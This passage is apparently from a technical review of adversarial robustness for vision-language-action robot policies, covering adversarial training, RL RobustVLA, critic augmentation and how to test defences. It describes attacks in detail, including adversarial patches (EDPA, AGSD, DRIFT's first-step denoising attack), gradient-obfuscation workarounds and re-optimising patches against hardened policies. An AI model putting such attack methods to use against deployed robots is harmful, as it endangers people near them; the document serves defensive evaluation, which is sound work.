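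These adversaries account for later steps, whereas PGD on recorded data, including offline RobustVLA's search for the worst action noise, optimizes each step separately. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. Suppose crossing the narrow bridge earns 10 points, crossing the wide one earns 8 and falling loses 20. If disturbed observations make the agent fall off the narrow bridge half the time, its average reward there is −5. A policy trained on total reward under attack would learn to take the wide bridge, while one trained only to act the same way with clean and disturbed observations would still choose the narrow one.

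### Training the policy and the adversary in turn

The adversary's best strategy depends on the policy, and the other way round. A method called Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries (ATLA) therefore trains them in turn:

1. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the policy's reward.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy on episodes in which the adversary interferes.
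3. Repeat both steps.

Ideally, the process ends when neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. With neural networks, it isn't guaranteed to reach that point. Training a second learner also takes much more computation, and Nakanishi and colleagues put the total at twice the usual number of training steps.

Even ordinary reinforcement learning takes many attempts for a VLA policy. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026), one such run collects 512 attempts in each of 300 rounds, or 153,600 in total. Each attempt lasts up to 240 steps, and the policy processes one observation for every five-step action chunk, so it processes up to 7.4 million observations during data collection. Each run used four data-centre graphics cards.

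Images make the adversary hard to train. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) point out in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that ATLA's adversary has to output as many numbers as the observation contains. For one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 150,528 numbers. A variant called PA-ATLA has the adversary choose a harmful action instead, which may take only seven numbers, and then uses the policy's gradient to find an image change that produces that action. With a single gradient step, each decision needs three passes through the policy instead of one. If the number of episodes also doubles, collecting the data takes about six times as much computation in the policy network.

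An adversary that changes actions or pushes the arm would cost less, because it needs no gradient through the policy. Nie and colleagues avoid training a separate adversary altogether. They train a second critic, a network that estimates future reward, on the worst action within the limit:

target = r + γ × min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)

Here Q is the critic's estimate, s′ the next state and a′ the next action. If the estimate is 5 for the intended action but falls to 2 for a slightly different one, the target uses 2. The policy learns to avoid situations where a small slip would do serious harm, such as carrying a cup along the edge of a table. The search covers only the action's few dimensions, so it should remain computationally practical for a VLA policy. However, Nie and colleagues tested it on standard control tasks, not on VLA policies.

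Andam and colleagues use ordinary episodes to estimate the reward a policy would receive under attack, giving more weight to episodes that an attacked policy would be more likely to produce. Their method requires guaranteed limits on how far an attack can move the network's output, and such limits are usually very loose for large networks.

The adversary may also be too weak to teach the policy much. Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produced the strongest attacker against one policy often worked badly against another, so they trained 2,328 attackers for each policy they tested. If training one attacker against a VLA policy took a day, training that many would take more than six years of computation.

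### What exists for VLA policies

A non-exhaustive search found no VLA policy trained by reinforcement learning against a learned adversary. The survey by Li and colleagues lists ATLA among defences for small networks that receive the state as a list of numbers. For VLA systems, it lists other defences, such as editing the camera image.

Researchers have built parts of the procedure. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that edits instructions, but left the policies' weights unchanged. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) introduced Q-DEG, which searches for varied, solvable scenes that make a policy fail. The policy then learns by imitating successful attempts from the search, not by reinforcement learning. This improved three VLA policies in held-out hard scenes, with gains of up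 to 43.78%.

Work on self-driving cars has gone further. In *VILTA* (2026), a vision-language model changes the path of a nearby vehicle while the driving policy trains by reinforcement learning. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports better driving when the scenario generator was restricted to dangerous situations that the car could still resolve. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) warns that frequent aggressive scenarios early in training can destabilise it, and so raises their intensity and frequency gradually. A VLA policy would probably need a similar schedule, since it learns little from attempts that all fail.

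A large number of parameters alone does not rule out adversarial training. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI has used trained attackers in training every production language model since GPT-5.2. But training a robot policy in simulation also requires simulating physics and rendering camera images at every step, which a language model doesn't need. *World-Env* (2025) replaces the simulator with a network that predicts the next image, which could make robot attempts easier to collect. However, an adversary trained this way might learn to exploit the network's prediction errors instead of the policy's weaknesses.

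### RL RobustVLA

Without a learned adversary, a developer can still penalise a policy for being sensitive to its input. Hongyin Zhang, Shuo Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *RobustVLA: Robustness-Aware Reinforcement Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their method, RL RobustVLA, minimises

L_PPO + 0.005 × R_Jac + 0.0005 × R_smooth

L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. The first penalty measures how strongly the probability of an action depends on the observation:

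R_Jac = average of min(‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G)

where G is a cap. Take a policy with one input and one output that draws its action from a bell curve with mean 3s and standard deviation 0.5. Averaged over its actions, the squared gradient is 3²/0.5² = 36. If training reduces the slope from 3 to 1, the penalty falls to 4, and an error of 0.1 in the observation moves the mean action by 0.1 instead of 0.3. However, the policy could also reach 4 by keeping its slope and widening the bell curve to a standard deviation of 1.5, which would make it less precise without making it less sensitive. The cap causes another problem. Above G, the penalty is constant and has no gradient, so as printed it does nothing to correct the most sensitive cases.

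The second penalty limits how much the policy changes from one round of training to the next:

R_smooth = average of ‖μ_new(s) − μ_old(s)‖²

where μ is the mean action. One version of the method also adjusts the disturbances during training. It makes them stronger when the running average of success exceeds 80% and weaker when it falls below 60%.

Hongyin Zhang and colleagues derive both penalties from a bound on how much reward the policy can lose compared with an ideal one. Up to a constant, the bound is

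H × L_r × L_f^H × (ε₀ + Σδᵢ + λεₛ + σ√d)

H is the number of steps, L_r limits how fast the reward changes, and L_f limits how much a difference between two states can grow in one step. In the brackets, ε₀ is the starting policy's distance from the ideal one, δᵢ is the change in update i, λ is the sensitivity to the observation, εₛ is the observation error, and σ√d is the typical size of action noise in d dimensions.

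The bound is too loose to be informative for a real task. If differences grow by 2% per step, L_f^H is about 52 after 200 steps, and the factor in front of the brackets is about 10,500 with L_r at 1. A total of 0.1 in the brackets then gives a bound of 1,050, but a policy that earns at most 1 per step can't lose more than 200. The derivation also assumes that rewards and movements change smoothly, but success jumps from 0 to 1 and a bowl can suddenly slip from the gripper.

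The term Σδᵢ also gives weak support for the second penalty. It counts every change to the policy as harmful, even changes that bring the policy closer to the ideal one, so the bound would be lowest with no training. Small updates may still be useful because they keep training stable.

The experiments started from OpenVLA-OFT, trained small added matrices instead of the full model, and took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. The next table gives average success (%) over the four LIBERO suites. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT after reinforcement learning without the two penalties.

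| Policy | Five image disturbances | Action noise | Image rotation and action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| RL RobustVLA | 82.5 | 54.8 | 78.7 |
| RL RobustVLA, adjusted disturbances | 82.2 | 54.7 | 82.1 |

The gains on single disturbances are small. Reinforcement learning without the penalties barely changed the policy's performance under image disturbances and made it worse under action noise. RL RobustVLA reversed that loss, but its 1.3-point lead over OpenVLA-OFT under action noise could be due to chance.

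Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement in the combined test. RIPT-VLA gained 8.7 points over OpenVLA-OFT, the two penalties added 0.5, and the adjusted disturbances added another 3.4. Nearly all of RIPT-VLA's gain came from the Long suite, where it completed 51.0% of attempts with rotated images alone but 72.2% with rotated images and action noise. Extra noise should not help, so the conditions or the training probably differed between the two tests.

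All these disturbances were random. The paper includes no optimised attack and no table of success without disturbances. Its noise levels also don't match those used for offline RobustVLA. In this paper, π0 completed 77.5% of attempts with Gaussian action noise of 0.1, while Guo and colleagues measured no successes with uniform noise of up to 0.1. The two teams probably scale the noise differently.

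### Why a gradient penalty does little against a large patch

A gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change in the input. Suppose an action depends on one input x through the curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). The slope at x = 0 is about 0.0009, so a gradient penalty there is close to zero. If the slope stayed the same, raising x to 1 would change the action by about 0.0009, but the action changes by almost 1 because the curve rises steeply in the middle. Small pixel changes keep the input near the flat part, but a patch can push it past the steep part.

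Limiting the policy's slope everywhere would rule this out, but the limit would have to be extremely strict. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 gives a change of length 1.5. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels can produce a change of length 87. To keep the action from changing by more than 0.05 under any such patch, the slope could be at most 0.0006. The policy would then hardly react when someone moved the bowl, because that can change the image by a similar amount.

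RL RobustVLA also measures the gradient at the internal vectors of the Llama 2 language model rather than at the pixels, which would take too much memory. Even if the penalty is low, a patch can change the action by moving those vectors a long way, as EDPA's patches are designed to do to the image features.

### Augmenting the critic instead of the actor

The simplest way to add visual variety to reinforcement learning is to alter the images during training. Grooten and Vanschoren tested where in PPO training to do this by post-training π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on the Spatial suite. PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts how well an attempt will go. They always collected attempts with clean images and altered the images only when updating the networks. One alteration blended each image equally with a random photograph, and the other shifted it by up to 10 pixels.

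When the actor received altered images, its success fell almost to zero. PPO's probability ratio helps to explain why:

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, where A is the action's advantage, ρ is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled, and clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. This is meant to stop the policy from changing too much in one update. If an action had a probability of 0.5 with the clean image but the network gives it 0.1 with the blended one, ρ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, far below 0.8, even though no weight has changed.

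If the action was good, with A = 1, PPO uses 0.2 and reinforces the action at a fifth of the normal strength. If it was bad, with A = −1, PPO takes the smaller of −0.2 and −0.8. Since −0.8 is constant, the policy learns nothing from that mistake. Long action chunks make such mismatches more likely because the ratio covers the whole chunk. For a chunk of five actions with seven numbers each, a ratio of 0.98 per number gives a total ratio of 0.49.

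Grooten and Vanschoren found that PPO clipped a larger share of updates when they augmented the actor's images. They did not test the obvious remedy, which is to compute the old probability from the altered image too. RL RobustVLA avoids the mismatch by disturbing the images while it collects attempts, so both probabilities are computed from the same image, and its training did not collapse. The failure therefore seems to come from altering the actor's images after the attempts are collected, not from training on disturbed images in general.

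The critic has no such ratio. It affects the actor through the estimated advantage, which builds on the change in predicted reward from one step to the next:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic's prediction V rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after a good movement. With no reward yet and γ at 0.99, δ is 0.09 and PPO makes the movement more likely. If a shadow makes the critic predict 0.4 instead, δ is −0.20 and PPO makes the movement less likely. Training the critic on altered images as well as clean ones should make such errors less common.

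The table gives success rates (%) on the ordinary Spatial tasks and on five kinds of visual change from LIBERO-Plus. The runs that altered only the actor's images, and GR00T's run that altered both, stopped after 100 of the 300 rounds.

| Training | π0.5, ordinary | π0.5, changed | GR00T, ordinary | GR00T, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.8 | 56.7 | 42.0 | 27.0 |
| PPO, clean images | 93.2 | 73.9 | 95.4 | 66.0 |
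| PPO, actor and critic blended | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| PPO, actor blended | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO, critic blended | 98.0 | 81.7 | 97.4 | 66.0 |
| PPO, critic shifted | 95.8 | 78.9 | 96.4 | 76.0 |

PPO training on clean images also raised success in changed scenes, but mostly because the policies got better at the tasks in general. After imitation learning, π0.5's success rate in changed scenes was 72% of its rate in ordinary scenes, and PPO raised this ratio to 79%. For GR00T, the ratio rose from 64% to 69%. These results roughly agree with *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, which found that reinforcement learning alone did little to improve performance under visual changes.

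Augmenting the critic improved π0.5 by up to 7.8 points and GR00T by up to 10.0 without lowering ordinary success. The best alteration depended on the policy's weakness. Blending raised π0.5's success with blur and fog from 40.7% to 67.8%, and shifting raised GR00T's success with changed camera views from 39.4% to 58.8%. Using both on the critic was worse than using the better one alone. Like the disturbances in RL RobustVLA, these alterations were random, not optimised.

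Each result comes from a single training run. The collapse occurred in both policies and is too large to be due to chance, but the size of the critic's benefit is less certain. All five blending strengths that Grooten and Vanschoren tried on π0.5 beat clean images, by 2.7 to 7.8 points, but they compared all five with the same clean run. The benefit also depends on when training stops. With changed camera views and with blur and fog, the clean run was still ahead by as much as 12 points after 200 rounds, and the augmented critic took the lead only in the last quarter of training.

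## Testing whether the robustness is real

When a hardened policy completes its task with an adversarial patch in view, the training may have removed the weakness, or the patch may just not suit the new weights. A developer can find out which with five tests:

1. Replay the patch that defeated the undefended policy.
2. Optimise a new patch against the hardened policy, with at least as many steps.
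3. Try attacks with a different objective from the one used in training.
4. Attack every camera at once.
5. Print the patch and run the real robot.

Passing a robustness test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

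### Replayed and re-optimised patches

Testing a defence by replaying a fixed patch can make it look better than it is. For example, a policy might predict the movement 2x₁ − x₂, where an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. The worst change is (0.1, −0.1), which moves the output by 0.3. If fine-tuning changes the prediction to x₁ + x₂, the old change has no effect, but (0.1, 0.1) still moves the output by 0.2. Replaying the old change would suggest complete protection, although the largest error has fallen by only a third.

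In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on OpenVLA-OFT, with EDPA patches on both cameras. For the adaptive attack, they optimized new patches against each policy for the same 50,000 steps. The table gives success rates (%) over 500 attempts per suite.

| Policy | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
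| EDPA-AF | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| SN-TRV | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Spatial update alone | 87.2 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Mean of two updates | 76.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |

On Goal, EDPA-AF keeps most of its benefit, outperforming the undefended policy by 74.0 points against the fixed patches and 63.2 against the new ones. On Long, the gain shrinks from 75.2 points to 33.8, so more than half of the apparent protection came from the mismatch between old patches and new weights.

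Under adaptive attack, SN-TRV, which adds weight changes learned on other tasks, performs about as well as EDPA-AF trained on the target suite. The two differ by 4.2 points on Goal and 2.8 on Long, and both differences could be due to chance.

A stronger attacker might lower the adaptive figures further. Zhang and colleagues optimised the patch for each camera separately, so a joint search might find a more harmful pair. They also used EDPA's objective, which EDPA-AF trains against. Xu and colleagues, who proposed EDPA-AF, do not state whether they re-optimised their patches against the hardened encoder, so their average of 34.2% on OpenVLA could come from either an adaptive or a non-adaptive test.

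If a defence relies on a signal, the adaptive attacker should target that signal too. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes a defence that checks whether the robot's appearance in the image matches its joint readings. The attacker adds a penalty, with weight λ, for disturbing the image features of the robot. When λ is small, the attacker's patch often succeeds but disturbs those features, and when λ is large, it preserves more of them but does little more harm than a random-noise patch. Testing several values of λ is better than testing one, because an attacker will choose whichever works.

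### An attack with a different objective

AGSD maximises the attention that the action tokens give to the patch, averaged over the last three layers in which they attend to the image. Zhang and colleagues compared it with EDPA on OpenVLA, which has one camera:

| Defence | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EDPA-AF | 60.4 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
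| SARF | 74.6 | 73.0 | 46.0 | 43.2 |

The paper describes the AGSD patches that defeated EDPA-AF as fixed and optimised against the undefended policy. An attacker would therefore not need the hardened policy's weights. A developer who had tested only with EDPA, however thoroughly, would have missed this weakness.

SARF, which trains the encoder to keep the policy's attention on what is relevant to the task, does well against both attacks. When Zhang and colleagues re-optimised AGSD against SARF in their earlier paper, the success rate was 73.5% on Goal and 43.2% on Long, almost the same as in the table. Either re-optimising did not help the attacker, or the later paper reused the earlier results.

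They report no such re-optimisation for UADA, UPA or EDPA. The most useful missing test is re-optimising UADA against SARF, because UADA can exploit any route through the network, not just attention.

### Every camera at once

A policy with two cameras can rely on one view when the other is attacked. On Goal, the undefended OpenVLA-OFT completed 88.8% of attempts with an EDPA patch on the third-person camera, 61.4% with one on the wrist camera and 22.2% with patches on both. A developer who attacked only the third-person camera would have concluded that this policy barely needed a defence.

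The two patches together also do more damage than expected from their separate results. Without a patch, the policy succeeds in 97.2% of attempts. If the patches acted independently, it would succeed in about 56% with both. On Long, the same calculation gives 35%, but the measured success rate is 10.0%.

EDPA-AF reduced this dependence on a clean second view. Against fixed patches on Long, it completed 86.8% of attempts with the third-person camera attacked, 90.8% with the wrist camera attacked and 85.2% with both attacked. Zhang and colleagues report results against adaptive attacks only when both cameras are attacked.

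### The printed patch

Printed patches can make real robots fail. Wang and colleagues mounted an 18 cm square patch on a rigid support, roughly facing the camera, and OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In *CertVLA* (2026), a physical patch cut π0.5's success rate from 90% to 40%.

A printed patch is usually weaker than the digital original, because the printer changes its colours and the camera sees it from different angles and distances. OpenVLA with EDPA-AF completed 3.5% of attempts under AGSD in simulation, while the policy with EDPA-AF on the PiPER arm completed 40.7% under a printed AGSD patch. The tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a developer who ran only the physical test would have thought EDPA-AF much more robust than it was in simulation.

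The PiPER trials also appear to be replays. The SARF experiments tested all the policies with the same printed patch, and neither PiPER study reports printing a new patch for the hardened policy. With a printed EDPA patch in view, EDPA-AF's success rates on four tasks ranged from 42% to 59%. A patch optimised against the hardened policy might lower these rates, as it did in simulation.

The SARF paper lists four printed patch sizes, from 5 by 5 cm to 20 by 20 cm, but gives only one success rate for each task and defence. The largest patch has 16 times the area of the smallest, so separate results for each size would be more useful.

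### When the search fails but the weakness remains

An adaptive attack follows the gradient of a loss. If a defence makes that gradient useless, the search fails even though harmful patches still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three causes:

- A step such as rounding has no useful gradient.
- Random changes inside the defence make each gradient differ from the last.
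- A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model robust. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

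Rounding is the simplest example. Suppose a policy outputs 2x, and a defence first rounds x to the nearest 0.1. The output is constant between jumps, so the gradient there is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. But raising x by 0.1 still raises the output by 0.2. The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass.

*DRIFT* found a similar effect when it tested a π0 policy with JPEG compression, which also rounds values. At a medium quality setting, an ordinary patch made the policy fail at 2% of the tasks it normally solved. When the search for a patch took the compression into account, the new patch made it fail at 28.7%. The compression still helped, but much less than the first test had suggested.

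Athalye and colleagues do not think that adversarial training works by hiding gradients. Gradient attacks on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues behaved as expected, and the network kept 47% accuracy under attack. But training against a weak attack can produce a network with misleading gradients, so an adversarially trained policy still needs to be checked for them.

On the Spatial suite, an AGSD patch optimised against the SARF-defended policy did barely more harm than a random patch. This could mean that the weakness is almost gone, but AGSD's objective may also become less effective once training has moved attention away from the patch. If p is the share of attention on the patch, the gradient with respect to the underlying attention score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. At such a low p, the attention term would have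 little influence on the search compared with the terms that disturb the image features. Maximising log p instead would give a gradient of 1 − p, which is nearly 1 when p is small. Nobody has shown that this problem occurred with SARF, but the change to the attack is small enough to be worth trying.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing:

- Attacks with one step do better than attacks with many.
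- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit at all still doesn't always succeed.

In the EDPA tests on OpenVLA-OFT, the re-optimised patches did more damage than the replayed ones to every hardened policy, as expected if the search for patches is working.

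A defence can show none of these signs and still rely on hidden gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside an image classifier and that had passed all five checks. With a pixel budget of 4, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence. π0 also starts every action from fresh random noise, so an attacker should average gradients over several samples of it.

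### The first denoising step

A weak attack can make even an undefended policy look much more robust than it is. *DRIFT* argues that π0, a flow-matching policy, had looked more robust than OpenVLA largely because earlier attacks ignored how π0 produces an action.

The new attack looks only at the first of the ten denoising steps that turn random noise into an action. It searches for a patch δ that maximises

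‖v(z, o + patch δ) − v(z, o)‖²

where z is the starting noise, o is the observation and v is the predicted velocity. The patch stays in the image for all ten steps. "First step" refers only to what the search measures.

The patch covered 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist camera's image. The search used 500 PGD steps and 696 recorded wrist images from the Spatial suite. The table gives the percentage of normally solved tasks that each patch made the policy fail, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The patches for π0.5 and the EDPA patch for π0 were 64 by 64 pixels.

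| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| UADA | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| EDPA | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 99.8 | 99.3 |

A patch smaller than EDPA's could reduce π0's success almost to zero, but a tester using only UADA and EDPA would have concluded that π0 keeps about three quarters of its success or more. In five recorded attempts, the attacked robot closed its gripper after about four control steps on average, instead of 46, and then moved around without approaching the bowl.

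The comparison is somewhat unfair to EDPA, which had 500 steps and one camera. Xu and colleagues used up to 50,000 steps and both cameras, and even then only reduced π0's success rate to 53.9%.

The attack was much weaker when the patch was optimised on all ten denoising steps, although using more steps might be expected to strengthen it. A patch optimised on the first three steps together caused failure in 77.5% of normally solved tasks, and one optimised on the first five did so in 79.7%. In a separate test, a patch optimised on all ten caused failure in 14.9%.

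Part of the reason is that the patch gradients from different steps point in different directions. The cosine similarity between the gradients for the first and last steps was about −0.35. Two gradients of length 1 with this similarity, such as (1, 0) and (−0.35, 0.94), add up to (0.65, 0.94), which has a length of 1.14 instead of 2. A move of length 1 in that direction makes only 57% as much progress on the first step's loss as the same move along the first step's own gradient. Over all ten steps, the summed gradient had 45% of the length it would have had if all the gradients had pointed in the same direction.

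The paper tested this explanation with PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another before adding them. Attack success rose from 92% to 100% with three steps and from 77% to 100% with five, but only from 14.9% to 30.9% with ten. Conflict between gradients therefore can't be the whole explanation. The 92% for three steps doesn't match the 77.5% in the main test.

The late steps are probably also a poor target for the patch search. Patches optimised on any one of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while patches optimised on a single later step made almost none fail. An early error changes the input to every step that follows, whereas an error in the last steps has little time to grow. When the patch was present at only one early step, the resulting deviation shrank at first and then grew about threefold, even though the remaining steps used clean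 images.

The policies attacked in these tests were undefended. EDPA-AF's 89.4% success rate for π0 on Goal was measured against EDPA patches, and EDPA was a far weaker attack on the undefended π0 than the first-step patch. A fair test would optimise a first-step patch against the hardened policy itself. Reusing an existing patch might reveal little, since a patch made for π0 made π0.5 fail only 8.9% of the tasks it normally solves.

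### What to report

A published robustness result should include the following:

- Attack budget: the size and position of the patch, the cameras it reaches, the number of search steps and what the attacker knows about the defence. It should cover more than one budget. When *DRIFT* limited the change to each pixel to 5% of its range, the patch defeated at most 8.2% of normally solved tasks. At 10%, it defeated 97%.
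- Number of episodes: the count for each condition. With 100 attempts instead of 500, chance can move a success rate near 50% by about ten points either way instead of four.
- Random-patch control: the same size and position as the optimised patch, on both the undefended and the hardened policy.
- Seeds: the results of several separate searches, including the most harmful patch as well as the average. UADA defeated 34.7% of π0.5's normally solved tasks on Spatial, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three seeds. This fits one patch that defeated nearly every task and two that defeated few, and an attacker would use the first.
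- Per-suite results: a separate figure for each suite. Under adaptive attack, EDPA-AF averages 64.6% over Goal and Long, but it completes 85.4% of attempts on one and 43.8% on the other.

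## Task success lost when nothing is attacking

Adversarial training can lower a policy's task success when nothing is attacking, and a robot in a kitchen or warehouse may work for years without meeting an adversarial patch. Before VLA policies existed, two studies of driving and mobile robots concluded that adversarial training did more harm than good. Researchers have since measured much smaller losses in VLA policies.

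### A robot that follows a person

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, studied a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network classified camera images of the person's gestures, which switched the robot on and off. A second used a LiDAR scan of 541 laser-measured distances to select one of seven movements, such as forward or backward to the left.

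They trained the gesture network on images altered by a single gradient step, with a budget of 1 or 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. For the LiDAR network, they replaced the small region around each training example with a "safety domain", a set of scans that all call for the same kind of response. Here the sets contained scans with an object less than 20 cm ahead, and the network had to avoid moving forward. The objective was

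average loss on ordinary data + λ × average over the sets of the worst loss in each set

To guarantee the result, they computed an upper limit on the loss for each set of scans instead of searching for the worst scan. Level 1 covered scans in which at least three neighbouring laser rays were blocked, level 2 required only one blocked ray, and level 3 allowed a wider range of distances for the other rays. They then tested every network in seven scenarios on the real robot.

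| Network | Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4 | 2 errors |
| Gestures | Budget 1 | 92.8 | 2 errors |
| Gestures | Budget 2 | 71.9 | 18 errors |
| LiDAR | Ordinary | 84.7 | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| LiDAR | Level 1 | 76.8 | 5 of 7 |
| LiDAR | Level 2 | 73.4 | 4 of 7 |
| LiDAR | Level 3 | 53.2 | 0 of 7 |

The undefended LiDAR network completed every scenario, although an attacker could make it choose "forward" when a large object was 10 cm away. The level 1 network was immune to that attack but could no longer get around boxes or along a narrow hallway.

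Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is a mistake on one input when the network gets nearly identical inputs right. A systematic error affects every input, and a conditional error affects only one part of the input space. They classify the gesture mistakes as transient because these were spread over all the scenarios. The LiDAR mistakes were conditional, since the level 1 and 2 networks failed only while moving forward, close to the situations that the safety rule covers. Trying again may fix a transient error, but a robot with a conditional error will probably fail in the same hallway every time.

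They also prove that the average loss is at least as high outside the safety domains as inside them. However, they assume most of this result, because the proof requires the loss on ordinary data to stay above the limit that training enforces inside the domains.

The gesture network is a poor test of the trade-off because the training produced little robustness. With a budget of 2, the network classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, about the same as random guessing among three gestures. Lechner and colleagues had fine-tuned only the last few layers, so the earlier layers still passed on features that the attack had disturbed. Malik and colleagues had the same problem when they trained LLaVA behind an unprotected image encoder.

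### Larger networks and an "order of magnitude"

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained 456 networks to steer a simulated car, recognise gestures or follow a person using LiDAR. The newer methods were larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, adjusted training settings and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also adds harmful noise to the network's weights during training.

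The driving networks predicted the curvature of the road from a camera image, with training budgets from 0 to 8. Each drove 200 simulated runs in summer and winter, the seasons in its training data, and 200 in autumn or at night. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Adversarial training harmed the larger network and the transformer less than the baseline, but at the larger budgets none of them could drive safely. It also made all the networks worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

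On the LiDAR task, safety training lowered accuracy from about 84% to 78% at level 1 and to 53% at level 3. Making the network 16 times larger recovered only a few points. No safety-trained network reached 80%, which the earlier trials suggested was the minimum for the physical robot.

For gestures, Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers this time. The clean accuracies (%) below come from newly collected test images, and the attacked accuracies come from validation images with an attack budget of 8, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

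| Network | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 93.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet50 | Budget 2 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| ResNet50 | Budget 8 | 51.8 | 60.7 |
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| ViT-Large | Budget 2 | 89.6 | 67.1 |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 | 47.2 | 58.0 |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 with AWP | 88.9 | 89.7 |

Some of the worst results look like failed training rather than a trade-off. Two larger ResNets trained with a budget of 8 scored 41.7% on the test images, barely above the 41.4% that a network would score by always answering "idle". The best result is better than the paper's conclusion suggests. The largest transformer with AWP lost no clean accuracy compared with its ordinary version, and was only 5.2 points below the best network of any kind.

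In the abstract, Lechner and colleagues write that the lost accuracy "still outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude". In the introduction, they compare the damage from adversarial training only with the single-digit improvements from newer methods, and say the damage is about ten times larger. The gesture results contradict the abstract's broader claim, because ResNet50 with a budget of 2 lost 17.5 points of clean accuracy but gained 53.0 under attack. That gain doesn't help a robot that nobody attacks, so whether the tradeoff is good depends on how often attacks happen.

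### Clean success before and after EDPA-AF

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues measured clean success for three VLA policies before and after EDPA-AF. Each rate (%) comes from 500 episodes. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates.

| Policy | Suite | Before | After | Drop (points) | Chance (±) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 79.2 | 77.2 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
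| OpenVLA | Long | 53.8 | 51.0 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 97.2 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 93.2 | 92.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| π0 | Goal | 93.8 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| π0 | Long | 81.0 | 78.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

For OpenVLA on Goal, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.792 × 0.208 / 500 + 0.772 × 0.228 / 500) = 0.026

or 2.6 points, and 1.96 times this gives the 5.1 in the table. None of the six drops is larger than chance could produce.

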